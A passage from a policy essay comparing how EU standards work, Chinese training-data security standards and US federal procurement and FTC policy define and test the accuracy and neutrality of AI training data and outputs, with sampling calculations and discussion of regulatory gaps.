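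The dataset standard is late. In July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a status list from Luxembourg, still showed it as under development, though a related standard on quality management had been published. Davenport, who convenes the group writing the dataset standard, outlined its June 2025 draft in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*. The draft had sections on raw data, annotations, release and maintenance. Davenport asked for help and singled out the law's phrase "strictly necessary", which concerns the use of sensitive personal data to detect bias, as hard to turn into a standard.

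CEN and CENELEC have adopted ISO's 2024 measures as a European standard. But companies that follow a standard can presume they comply with the law only after the European Commission has reviewed it and cited it in the EU's Official Journal. In February 2026, the Commission said it had not yet cited any standard for the AI Act, in reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

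National standards bodies appoint the experts on JTC 21. According to Council of the EU slides, participants come from organisations in more than 20 countries. Four EU-funded European groups also follow the work, representing small businesses, consumers, environmental interests and trade unions. Seven Commission officials attend as non-voting observers.

Outsiders have difficulty learning more. The European Commission told the Ombudsman that the committee's internal website shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them. The Commission cited a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. Corporate Europe Observatory, the campaign group whose complaint led to the inquiry, says a few large companies dominate. The questionnaire is some evidence against this, but its results are on the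 same restricted website, and a head count would not show who does most of the drafting.

ISO also works through national bodies. According to the ballot notice (ISO, 2024), they voted on the final draft of the data quality measures over eight weeks in the summer of 2024, with the American standards institute as secretariat.

In Europe, a finished draft goes to a public enquiry. For the quality management standard, countries had 12 weeks to vote and comment, and 17 partner organisations could also comment, according to Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. The European trade union federation, ETUC, says in its *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) that any stakeholder in a member country may comment without belonging to the national body. A historian who thinks the dataset standard handles disputed records badly could therefore object.

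To speed up the AI standards, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that if a draft wins enough support at the enquiry, they can skip the formal vote that normally follows. They can then deal with comments in the next version, so an objection to the draft might have to wait until then. They call this exceptional and temporary. The law firm CMS reports that the fast track covers the drafts on datasets and bias, and that critics think it weakens the principle of consensus. After the Commission cites a standard, only member states and the European Parliament can lodge a formal objection, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

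The European Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She also urged it to press the standards bodies for more openness. In an April 2026 letter to the Commission, she had noted that the EU's top court requires public access to finished standards but has not ruled on access to agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

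### Whether the committees are deciding political questions

Critics argue that committees like JTC 21 settle political questions while treating them as technical, and that people who never see the minutes have to live with the results. The first criticism has some support in the European Commission's refusal to accept an existing ISO/IEC standard for AI management systems as a way to comply with the Act. The Commission said it refused partly because the standard and the Act were based on fundamentally different understandings of "risk". If defining "risk" can involve a choice about whom the law protects, defining "correctness" probably can too.

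Defenders can answer that the accuracy measures leave the choice of reference record to the user. The ISO formula does, and it works equally well with Ukraine's gazetteer and Russia's. A committee of engineers that tried to draw the border of Crimea would deserve far more criticism than one that declined to. ISO has taken a similar approach elsewhere. Users of ISO/IEC 25012 decide whether that standard takes precedence over their own industry's data quality standards, according to a preview from EVS, the Estonian standards body.

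The reply is partly right, but the formula still contains choices. It gives every error the same weight, so a misspelled country counts as much as a town assigned to the wrong side of a war. It also leaves the choice of reference to the user, which for a recruitment tool is normally the company selling it. If a government is building the system, or can tell companies which register to use, the government decides what the formula counts as accurate.

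The reply also fits awkwardly with what the European Commission expects of European standards. The Commission told the Ombudsman that its review checklist calls for wording that leaves "no room for arbitrary choices" and for tests that others can reproduce. Two laboratories using different references could each apply the ISO ratio correctly to the 1,000 towns and report 0.990 and 0.950. To make the test reproducible, prEN 18284 would have to either name a reference for each kind of data or require developers to disclose the one they used. Naming a reference is a political decision that the drafters have reason to avoid.

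Disclosure seems the better option. Rules could require anyone reporting an accuracy score to name the reference record, its date and the items they left out, and to give a second score where official records conflict. A buyer would then see that accuracy for the towns was 0.950 against Russia's gazetteer and 0.990 against Ukraine's, and could ask the developer why it chose one over the other.

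## Accuracy in China's rules for training data

China's rules include numbers that Article 10 of the EU's AI Act lacks, such as how many texts a company should sample from its corpus and what share may fail. Most of these numbers concern illegal or politically unacceptable text. The main regulation also lists truth and accuracy as aims, but the standards contain far less detail on how to test for them.

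### From ensuring accuracy to improving it

In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published a draft regulation on generative AI. Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) translated it as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*. Article 7 of the draft required companies to be able to ensure the "veracity, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data, and Article 4 required their models' output to be "true and accurate".

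No developer could have complied, because every large corpus contains errors and, as Kalai and colleagues proved, a model trained on error-free data would still make mistakes. When every company breaks a rule, the regulator can choose which companies to punish.

The regulator and six other agencies issued the final version that July. In the copy held in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), the revised Article 7 requires companies to take "effective measures" to improve the quality of training data and to "increase the truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of it. A similar duty to make outputs more accurate and reliable replaced the draft's duty on outputs. The draft had banned models from generating "false information", but the final text bans "fake and harmful information", which leaves out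 harmless mistakes. The final text also drops the draft's fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, though authorities can still suspend a service or punish a company under other laws.

Cai (2023), who compared the two versions for the law firm Zhong Lun in *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》对比稿*, judged the final duties more restrained and more encouraging towards AI. The duties are also harder to enforce, because the Measures give no baseline for the improvement. For example, a company that removes one hoax site makes its corpus slightly more truthful. Officials decide whether that is enough, and they can require the company to explain its data sources and annotation rules.

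In *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, an official question-and-answer text on the Measures, the government says it issued them because generative AI had brought economic opportunities but also false information, misuse of personal data, data security problems and discrimination. It meant to give development and security equal weight. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University has translated many of the Chinese rules. CSET (2025) notes that some of the risks they list, such as algorithmic bias and leaks of personal data, are widely recognised abroad, while others are specific to China's tightly censored internet.

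### How a company screens its corpus

The Measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so a laboratory that never offers its model to that public is exempt. Companies whose services could shape public opinion or mobilise people must also pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the regulator. The main standard for this process is GB/T 45654, in force since 1 November 2025 (State Administration for Market Regulation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2025, English version by CSET). The "T" marks it as recommended rather than compulsory. But its introduction states that it supports filing and testing, and under an earlier version from TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, companies were to submit an assessment report when they filed (*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial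 Intelligence Services*, 2024). A company that wants to launch a chatbot therefore has a strong reason to follow the standard.

Suppose a company wants to collect data from a local history website that gives the wrong year for a bridge. Under the standard, it first checks a random sample of the site. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy information", the company may not collect from the site. After collecting, it samples the material again and may not train on it if it exceeds the same limit. The standard does not set a sample size for either check.

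"Illegal and unhealthy information" mainly means text with any of 29 listed risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", including inciting separatism, harming the national image, pornography, and "false and harmful information". Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial offences such as copyright infringement, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as privacy. The wrong year on the bridge page is false but not obviously harmful, so the page should pass.

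A source can be a web domain, a data supplier or an open dataset, and which of these is used affects whether the data passes. If every page of a website is banned material, a company that crawls the site directly has to reject it. If the same pages make up 3% of a large open dataset and the rest is clean, the dataset passes. The company then has to remove the banned pages later, when it filters all its training data with methods such as keywords, classifiers and human spot checks.

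Companies must also use several sources for each language and type of data, and combine foreign sources "reasonably" with domestic ones. "Foreign" includes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. The companion standard on training data, *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (GB/T 45652, State Administration for Market Regulation, 2025), makes the first rule more exact by requiring at least two sources of each type, each supplying at least 1% of the data. Neither standard gives a ratio of foreign to domestic text. The rule on combining sources probably raises the share of text published under Chinese censorship in Chinese models' training data, although Chinese state-coordinated media also gets into the training data of foreign models without such a rule.

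An appendix to GB/T 45654 recommends a keyword-filtering library of at least 10,000 terms, updated weekly. It should have at least 200 terms for each of the eight political and social risks and 100 for each kind of discrimination. These minimums add up to 2,500, so the company chooses how to divide the other 7,500 or more. Although keywords are good at finding topics, they are poor at finding falsehoods, because an article that debunks a rumour usually contains the same words as the rumour.

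The company then tests what is left. People check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96% must pass. The company also uses keywords, classifiers or similar tools to check at least another 10% of the data, and at least 98% must pass. In GB/T 45654 these tests are in an appendix labelled "for reference". GB/T 45652 has nearly the same tests in its main text, and a company that misses either pass mark does not comply.

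### What a sample of 4,000 can show

If a share p of the corpus would fail, and inspectors read n texts chosen at random, the standard error of the share they find is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.04 × 0.96 / 4,000) ≈ 0.0031

If 4% of the sample fails, the share of the whole corpus that would fail is probably between about 3.4% and 4.6%. The size of the corpus barely affects this range.

A sample of 4,000 passes if no more than 160 texts fail. The chance of passing falls quickly as the true share rises.

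| True share of failing texts | Chance that the sample passes |
|---|---|
| 3.0% | over 99.9% |
| 3.5% | 96% |
| 4.0% | 52% |
| 4.5% | 7% |
| 5.0% | 0.2% |

This is a reasonably precise test of the overall share if the company draws only one sample, but the standard does not limit how many it can draw. If 4.5% of a corpus would fail, a company that drew ten samples and reported the best would have about an even chance of passing.

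A corpus can pass and still contain many failing documents. Olmo 3's final mixture includes about three billion web pages. A corpus of that size that just met the 96% mark would contain about 120 million failing documents.

The sample is also very unlikely to include any of a small group of documents that all push the same claim. If 30,000 of the three billion pages repeated one invented story, there would be a 96% chance that none of them were among the 4,000. This could be a serious gap, because Krestnikov's experiments with small models suggest that false claims which agree with each other do more damage than scattered errors. The 10% sample would include about 3,000 of the pages, but the tools would have to detect them.

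These calculations assume that inspectors judge every text correctly. If they overlook a quarter of the failing texts, a measured failure rate of 4% means a true rate of about 5.3%. For pornography or a leaked phone number, a second reader could catch most of the mistakes. But two careful readers could disagree about whether an article harms the national image, and a bigger sample would not resolve the disagreement.

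The technical test has negligible sampling error with 300 million texts, but its result depends on the tool. A company that filters its corpus with a keyword list and then tests it with the same list should score close to 100%, because it has already removed the texts that match.

### Questions a model must refuse and must answer

GB/T 45654 also has companies build two lists of at least 500 test questions each. The first contains questions the model should refuse, with at least 20 for each of the 17 political, social and discrimination risks. The second contains questions it should not refuse, covering China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age, occupation and health. Testers draw at least 300 questions from each list. The model must refuse at least 95% of those from the first list and no more than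 5% of those from the second.

These output tests also affect post-training. The standard suggests that companies use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then test it again. If monitoring finds a problem after launch, the company has to correct the model with methods such as further fine-tuning.

Because of the second list, a company can't pass by making its model avoid every question about China. The model has to discuss the country's history, and at least 90% of its answers in a separate test of at least 1,000 questions must contain none of the listed risks. The easiest way to meet both requirements is probably to train the model on answers the company expects officials to accept.

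Training data has no similar protection. The tests count the bad texts a company keeps but not the good texts it deletes, so a company unsure about an article on a famine or a protest has little reason to keep it. If its filter deletes a hundred true articles of this kind, the company's score can only stay the same or improve.

### "Mainstream perception" as a criterion

GB/T 45654 comes closest to defining accuracy in its section on outputs. Companies have to make what their models generate conform more closely to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception", a phrase that TC260 had already used in 2024. Of the five senses of accuracy, the phrase mainly describes agreement with opinion, but the standard does not specify whose opinion counts, as of what date, or how widely people must share it.

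Following mainstream opinion is often sensible. A chatbot that answers medical questions should normally give the advice in current guidelines, even if one recent paper disagrees. The annotation standard GB/T 45674, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025), also gives an example that is easy to accept. It shows a good and a bad answer to a question about building a perpetual motion machine. The good answer explains that the machine would break the laws of thermodynamics, while the bad one gives instructions. A note classes the bad answer as seriously out of line with scientific knowledge or mainstream perception.

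In that example, science and mainstream opinion agree. The drafters give no example of a conflict between them, such as the one that arose when Marshall and Warren argued that a bacterium caused ulcers. The section on outputs joins the two with "and", but the risk list in the Chinese text, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), uses "or" (科学常识或主流认知). Read literally, the "or" means that a statement could fit the science and still count as inaccurate because most people reject it.

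Censorship further weakens the criterion. In Goldman's argument about experts, a second person who always repeats the first adds no evidence. If a government decides what people may publish about a protest, agreement among a thousand published accounts is poor evidence of what happened, and may not even show what most people privately believe.

The criterion also has a limited role in choosing training data. Gross inaccuracy is listed under A.5, which covers risks in services with high safety needs, such as medical advice, finance and critical infrastructure. The 29 risks that companies use to screen sources do not include A.5. A website with false claims on every page, such as one arguing that the Earth is flat, could therefore pass the 5% test unless the company also judged those claims harmful.

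Later checks might still catch inaccurate text. The appendix recommends that the classifiers used for filtering cover all 31 risks, including the two in A.5. The standard also defines the pass rate for outputs as the share that contain none of the 31 risks, and a strict inspector might apply the same definition to the corpus.

A true text can also fail. The entry on harming the national image does not mention falsehood, so an accurate report of an official's crimes could count against a source. An encyclopedia article that calls Taiwan a country could fail as separatism, whatever its author meant by "country".

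### Who checks the facts

GB/T 45652 requires companies to assess the truthfulness (真实性, which can also mean authenticity) of their pretraining and fine-tuning data. The draft version, *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (State Administration for Market Regulation, 2024), had no such requirement. The final standard sets no method or pass mark for the assessment. An evaluator checks documents and logs to see whether the company carried it out, so a company could find that a tenth of its corpus was false and still meet the requirement.

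The rules for fine-tuning data are more specific. Companies have to check it for "wrong knowledge", and in specialist fields also for misleading, invented or altered content. If they train on text from another model, they must check it for false information the other model may have made up. Under the standard, Chinese companies would therefore check facts mainly in post-training, as most developers elsewhere do.

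Under GB/T 45674, an annotator writes or labels an answer and a different person reviews it. Accuracy here means that factual statements are correct, including those about geography, history and science. If several annotators disagree, an arbitrator makes the final decision and records it. Before starting work, annotators take an exam on the relevant law, the annotation rules, the software, data security and how to recognise risky content. The listed topics do not include geography, history or science. An arbitrator could therefore settle a dispute about the causes of a war while knowing little about that war, although companies are free to hire historians.

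Errors and illegal content also have different consequences. For ordinary annotations, which are meant to teach a model to do tasks, inspectors check a sample from each batch. If they find inaccurate content, the annotators redo the work. If they find illegal or unhealthy content, the company has to discard the whole batch. For safety annotations, which teach a model to respond acceptably to risky questions, a reviewer has to approve every item.

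There are practical reasons for some of this. An annotator can correct a wrong date in a few seconds, while illegal material in a batch may be a sign that someone tampered with it. Companies also have a reason to avoid errors, because redoing a batch is expensive. But if one batch contains a wrong date for a treaty and another contains a sentence that insults a revolutionary hero, the company has to discard only the second.

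### Who wrote the standards and who follows them

The companies that take these tests helped write them. GB/T 45654 lists 41 drafting organisations, of which 23 are companies, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, Ant, iFlytek, DeepSeek, MiniMax, 01.AI, Kuaishou and Lenovo. The others include leading universities, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, and the national computer emergency response centre. A government standards institute is listed first.

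Industry involvement may explain why many of the requirements are practical. A few people can read 4,000 texts in a couple of weeks, and most large developers already use keyword lists and classifiers. Industry involvement could also explain why the tests are fairly easy to pass, but the list does not show who argued for what.

Companies had much less discretion over political content. The list of forbidden content closely follows Article 4 of the Interim Measures, which the government had already issued. GB/T 45654 also requires staff who monitor a service to keep up with national policy. The reference for accuracy on political subjects therefore seems to be current law and policy, and a text that was acceptable last year may have to be removed when the policy changes.

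In December 2025, CSET wrote that it was unclear how far companies would heed the standards while rushing to release new models. In a note to its 2026 translation of GB/T 45654, it gave the same reason for doubting that the stricter measures were enforceable. The standards were also hard to obtain, at least for outsiders. China issued all three in April 2025, but GB/T 45654 appeared on the committee's website only at the end of June. CSET had still not found a public copy of the other two by 19 December, seven weeks after they took effect.

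These reasons for doubt are not evidence that companies break the rules. There is also reason to expect companies to comply with at least the political parts, because they need the regulator's goodwill and can lose their service if they refuse to correct a serious violation. They face no comparable risk from an unnoticed error about a bridge. US tests of Chinese models can show what the models answer, but not whether a developer read 4,000 texts or how many it rejected.

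The assessment records would be the best evidence. Companies keep them and regulators can inspect them, but officials who do so have to protect state and commercial secrets. Publishing the pass rates and a few hundred rejected texts would let outsiders see how often a company removed something because it was false.

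## Truthfulness and neutrality in United States federal policy

The United States has no general rule that training data must be accurate. The federal government has set conditions for the models it buys. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, proposed treating some hidden ways of shaping a model's answers as deception. Both policies mainly concern answers, so they affect training data only indirectly.

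### Two principles for models the government buys

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025). The order tells agencies to buy only large language models developed in line with two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", a model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

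The second principle bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs, unless the user asks for those judgments or can easily find out about them. Vendors can meet the disclosure condition by publishing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question. Read alone, the exception would let a vendor sell a model with a declared political slant. But the model would still have to be "neutral" and "nonpartisan", and the order does not explain how to reconcile this requirement with the exception.

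Neither of the order's principles mentions training data. The order covers only government purchases and urges caution about regulating models sold on the private market, so a company that sells nothing to federal agencies can ignore it. A federal vendor could change its system prompt or post-training for government customers, which costs far less than training a new model on a different corpus.

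### The case for the policy

The order's best example of bias is an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Founding Fathers and Vikings. The order attributes this to training that put DEI ahead of accuracy. It does not name the product, but the description fits Google's Gemini, which Google paused from generating images of people in February 2024 after similar errors. Portraits of the Founding Fathers survive, so anyone can check the images against an undisputed record.

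Its other two examples have less to do with accuracy. One model refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made such images for people of other races. This is unequal treatment, but it involves no false statement. Another model answered that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. Most people would probably reject that answer, but it is a moral judgment, so no register or encyclopedia could show it is wrong.

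Research on training text gives the policy broader support. In the datasets that Ceron and colleagues linked to models' policy positions, more documents leaned left than right. The imbalance may be larger than they measured, because their classifier missed left-leaning articles more often than right-leaning ones.

This suggests that a model can lean left without anyone at the company intending it. The order's ban on encoding judgments covers only what developers do "intentionally", so it might not apply to a lean that came from the web. The general duty to be neutral might apply, but to comply, a developer would need a target. It could aim for equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning documents, the average views of American voters, or whatever position the evidence best supports on each issue. These targets would produce different models, and the order does not specify which to use.

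Supporters also argue, more simply, that any buyer may decide what to buy. A benefits office needs a chatbot that explains the rules correctly to every applicant and has good reason to reject one that argues for or against the rules. Even a Lawfare article that criticizes how the government has put the principles into practice calls them great principles to aim for, at least "on the surface".

### What vendors must disclose

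On 11 December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, issued memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The memo requires agencies to put the two principles into contracts for language models. It exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the principles to them too. It also exempts models that agencies obtain under a free, open-source licence, although agencies should still examine them before use.

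In every solicitation for a language model, an agency must ask the vendor for its acceptable use policy, a summary card, resources such as user guides, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. The card may describe the model, the whole system or the data, and vendors rarely produce all three kinds. A vendor could therefore meet this minimum with a model card that has a paragraph on training but no list of sources.

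An agency may ask for more if its planned use of the model calls for it, and a footnote suggests that public-facing models may need extra documents. At this second level, agencies can ask about actions during pretraining and post-training that would affect the "factuality and grounding" of outputs (grounding means tying an answer to a source). An agency could ask, for example, whether the developer removed known hoax sites or gave encyclopedias extra weight. It could also ask which training took place outside the United States, what the content filters block, and whether the vendor changed the model to comply with the rules of any government other than the US federal government, such as the EU's AI Act or the rules of China's regulator or an American state.

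These questions concern the training corpus, but the memo sets no standard for the answers. It doesn't give a maximum error rate, name a reference record or require a developer to remove any text. The agency decides whether the answers are good enough and can decline to buy. Under the memo, agencies should also avoid requiring vendors to disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

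Many vendors will not know the answers. Agencies often buy models through resellers or as part of larger software products, and the memo acknowledges that what a reseller can provide depends on the developer's cooperation. Developers have often kept their data selection methods secret, as Albalak and colleagues noted, so a reseller may be able to pass on only what the developer has published.

Agencies can also request the results of bias tests, including tests with "prompt pairs" on political topics. For example, if a model refuses 30 of 200 requests for essays in favour of left-wing policies but only 5 of 200 requests for essays in favour of matching right-wing ones, it is treating the two sides differently. This test is useful because nobody has to decide which policies are right. It works less well on factual claims, because the evidence may support one side of a pair more than the other.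 A model that wrote equally confident essays for and against the claim that vaccines cause autism would score as balanced, even though the essay supporting the claim would be wrong.

Under the executive order, if a vendor breaks the contract's terms on the principles and does not fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for decommissioning the model. In its memo, OMB tells agencies to label the relevant terms as material to eligibility and payment, which makes it easier to end a contract for default. The memo lapses after two years, on 11 December 2027, unless OMB's director decides otherwise, but the executive order has no expiry date.

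A vendor can reduce a language model's false answers but, given Kalai and colleagues' proof, can't promise that there will be none. Lawfare goes further, objecting that models merely reflect patterns in their training data and have "no mechanism" for determining factuality. This seems too strong, because the best automatic system in the test by Semnani and colleagues picked out contradictory facts in Wikipedia well above chance, and models with search tools can compare an answer with a source.

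### "Ideological dogmas" in four documents

The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, has drafted a standard contract clause based on the principles. It published one version in March 2026 and a revised version in June. The order contains a phrase that the memo omits, the March draft restores and the June draft omits again.

| Document | Date | Wording | Status |
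|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14319 | July 2025 | "ideological dogmas such as DEI" | In force |
| OMB memo M-26-04 | December 2025 | "ideological dogmas" | Lapses in December 2027 unless extended |
| GSA draft clause | March 2026 | "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" | Replaced by the June draft |
| GSA revised clause | June 2026 | "ideological dogmas" | Proposal |

The memo presents the second principle as the order's own, with a footnote to the relevant section, but omits "such as DEI" without indicating the omission. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the March draft, restored the example but left out the exception for judgments that the user asks for or can easily see. Read literally, the draft clause would have prohibited a contractor from building in a political judgment even if the contractor disclosed it to everyone.

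The June version of the clause drops the reference to DEI, according to Jenner & Block and Crowell & Moring, two law firms that compared the drafts. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) and Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) both say that it prohibits manipulation in favour of ideological dogma generally. NOTUS's *Tech Companies Are Rejecting Trump’s Proposed ‘Woke’ AI Ban* quotes the new sentence, which ends with "ideological dogmas".

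Dropping the example may change little in practice, because the memo and the clause both carry out an order that still names DEI. A contracting officer who is unsure what counts as dogma can consult the order. Its broad definition of DEI includes suppressing or distorting facts about race or sex, which would violate the truth-seeking principle anyway, but it also includes the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism.

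Some of these concepts involve claims that researchers can test. Suppose a federal analyst asks a model whether unconscious bias affects hiring. Under the first principle, the model should describe the studies and say where they conflict. Under the order's definition, an answer that uses the concept to explain the results might count as DEI. The vendor would have to guess which principle the agency cares about more. With the example gone, vendors have a stronger argument that a fair summary of research is not dogma, and a future administration could apply the same words to different ideas.

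### How the procurement clause would reach training data

The June draft comes closer to regulating the training corpus than the order or the memo. According to Pullin and colleagues, it lists the selection of training data, fine-tuning and system prompts among the ways ideological content might get into a model. A developer that chose sources to favour a political position could not defend itself by showing that it never instructed the model to take that position.

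The June draft is also stricter about results, requiring contractors to ensure that a system follows the principles, where the March version required only "commercial efforts" to do so. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, told NOTUS that guaranteeing factual accuracy is not technically possible. An agency could interpret "ensure" sensibly and punish only careless or deliberate failures, but contractors would be relying on its goodwill.

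Other changes favour contractors. The March draft had no limit on decommissioning costs, while the June draft caps the amount a contractor pays. As Crowell & Moring explains, under the June draft a contractor pays only if it fails to fix a problem after a specific written notice, and the government has to share enough information for the contractor to understand the finding. Contractors also do not have to reveal source code, model weights or trade secrets. A detailed list of training sources might well count as a trade secret. If so, an agency could forbid biased data selection but have trouble detecting it.

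The government would look for bias mainly by testing a model's answers. Both drafts allow it to run automated tests at any time using its own benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a method for scoring the answers. The GSA's March draft never required it to disclose the questions or the scoring, while the June draft requires it to do so if it cites bias as the reason for acting against a contractor. Some secrecy makes sense, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass them. However, this secrecy also means that a contractor would see the benchmark's answer key only after failing.

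The March draft also told contractors to check outputs regularly against "verified factual sources", but it did not say who verifies them. The choice of source hardly matters when checking the date of a treaty, but it could decide whether a model passes when checking the number of people killed in a recent war.

The clause is not yet binding. GSA's June notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), asked for comments by 3 August and mentioned two possible next steps, formal rulemaking or a "deviation" (an approved departure from the normal acquisition rules). In late August, BDO's *Proposed GSAR 552.239-7001* still described GSA as collecting comments before a formal proposal. Since December 2025, however, the memo has already required agencies to include terms on the two principles in new solicitations.

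### A government test of Chinese models

The government already publishes one kind of test that grades models' answers to political questions. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 asked the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, to evaluate Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. That September, CAISI reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" party narratives as the American models in the comparison.

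A difference this large is unlikely to be an accident. One would expect a higher score given China's rules on training data and answers. The result is also useful to an agency choosing a model, since a diplomat who asks for a summary of a dispute with Beijing does not want Beijing's version presented as fact.

The fourfold ratio also depends on which narratives were on the list and who judged them inaccurate. CAISI, which endorsed the judgment that they were false or misleading, is part of a government that disputes many of them. This does not mean the judgments were wrong. If a model denies that soldiers killed protesters in Beijing in 1989, a tester can cite hospital records, photographs and witnesses. But if it describes Taiwan as part of China, the tester has to separate a false claim about who governs the island from a legal claim that the US government has long treated carefully.

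A test that counts only Chinese official narratives also can't show whether American models repeat American ones. That would require a matching list of doubtful US government claims and asking Chinese and American models the same questions. A foreign university or a panel with members from several countries could do this. Publishing the answer key would also help, because readers could exclude items they considered matters of opinion and see whether the gap between the two groups remained.

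### The FTC's proposal on "suppression of accuracy"

The procurement rules cover only government purchases, but the FTC's proposal would apply to AI products sold to the public. The proposal came from Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on the same day as the OMB memo. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the order directed the FTC to explain how federal law overrides state laws that "require alterations of the truthful outputs of AI models". The order cited Colorado's AI Act as an example.

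The FTC voted 2-0 to publish its proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) on 1 July and took comments until the end of the month. The proposal interprets Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Under the usual test, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. The Federal Register still listed the statement as a proposal at the end of August, and no final version seems to have followed.

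The FTC's argument starts from the premise that people who ask an AI system a question usually want a true answer, even if they do not say so. TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy group, quotes the draft policy's statement that "truth and accuracy are in many cases implicit objectives" of such requests. Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* adds that the FTC cites data suggesting that, more than 90% of the time, people accept AI answers without checking them. The FTC also acknowledges in the draft that users may want brevity or clarity as well as accuracy, and that someone writing fiction may want something untrue.

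The 90% figure measures behaviour, which is only indirect evidence of what people expect. Someone may accept a recipe without checking because little is at stake, or accept a legal answer because checking would take hours. Even so, people who do not check are more exposed if a company has secretly changed the answers. Sayyed (2026) supports this part of the proposal in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*. He calls the concern "genuine" and argues that people who rely on AI for important decisions deserve to know if a system pursues aims they would not expect, but he thinks other parts of the proposal depart from how the FTC normally analyses deception.

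Other commenters doubt that models can be expected to be accurate. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), three digital rights groups, argue in a joint comment that models represent patterns in language, not ground truth. They may be right, but the FTC's claim is about consumers. People who wrongly believe that a chatbot looks up facts are easier to mislead, and companies that advertise accuracy have encouraged that belief.

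The next premise is that "steering" a model towards an aim the user did not ask for, and would not expect, can be deceptive if the company hides it. The FTC emphasises ideological aims in its announcement, but the principle seems broader. ZwillGen, a law firm that opposes the draft, reads it in *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026) as covering any undisclosed objective other than accuracy. If a tax chatbot has secret instructions never to mention a deduction its owner dislikes, a user who pays too much tax as a result has been misled, whether the owner's motive was political or commercial.

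Most ways companies shape models are much less clear than this. ZwillGen argues that the FTC misunderstands how developers build AI systems and what "accurate" means. For example, no version of Olmo 3 existed before its developers chose which pages to keep, so there was no natural, accurate set of answers for them to steer away from.

The FTC can reply that it does not need an unsteered model as a baseline, because it can compare a company's instructions to its model with what the company tells customers. If a company advertises a neutral assistant but instructs it in the system prompt to favour one party, the FTC can prove deception without deciding which party is right. This is probably the strongest form of the policy, and it answers part of the objection from Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF that the FTC would become the arbiter of accuracy. It works best for written instructions.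 A quality filter that happens to drop more pages from one side leaves no similar evidence of intent, and consumers probably have no expectations about quality filters.

It is also hard to know how common secret steering is. According to BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026), all but one of the statement's examples are hypothetical.

The proposal does not cover hallucinations, which are false answers that nobody intended the model to give. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026), it targets companies that steer outputs towards undisclosed ideological objectives. Spencer Fane describes the targeted answers as worse "by design rather than by technical limitations". Excluding hallucinations is practical because most companies warn users about them and none can yet eliminate them, so treating every false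 answer as deception would make every chatbot illegal.

But design choices and limitations are hard to separate. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist partly because developers grade models on tests that reward guessing. A company that knows this and keeps using such tests has made a choice that lowers accuracy, even if it has no political aim. A wrong answer affects the user the same way whatever its cause. The FTC's statement would not cover most inaccuracies that come from a training corpus, such as a model repeating the wrong year for a bridge.

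### The claim against Colorado

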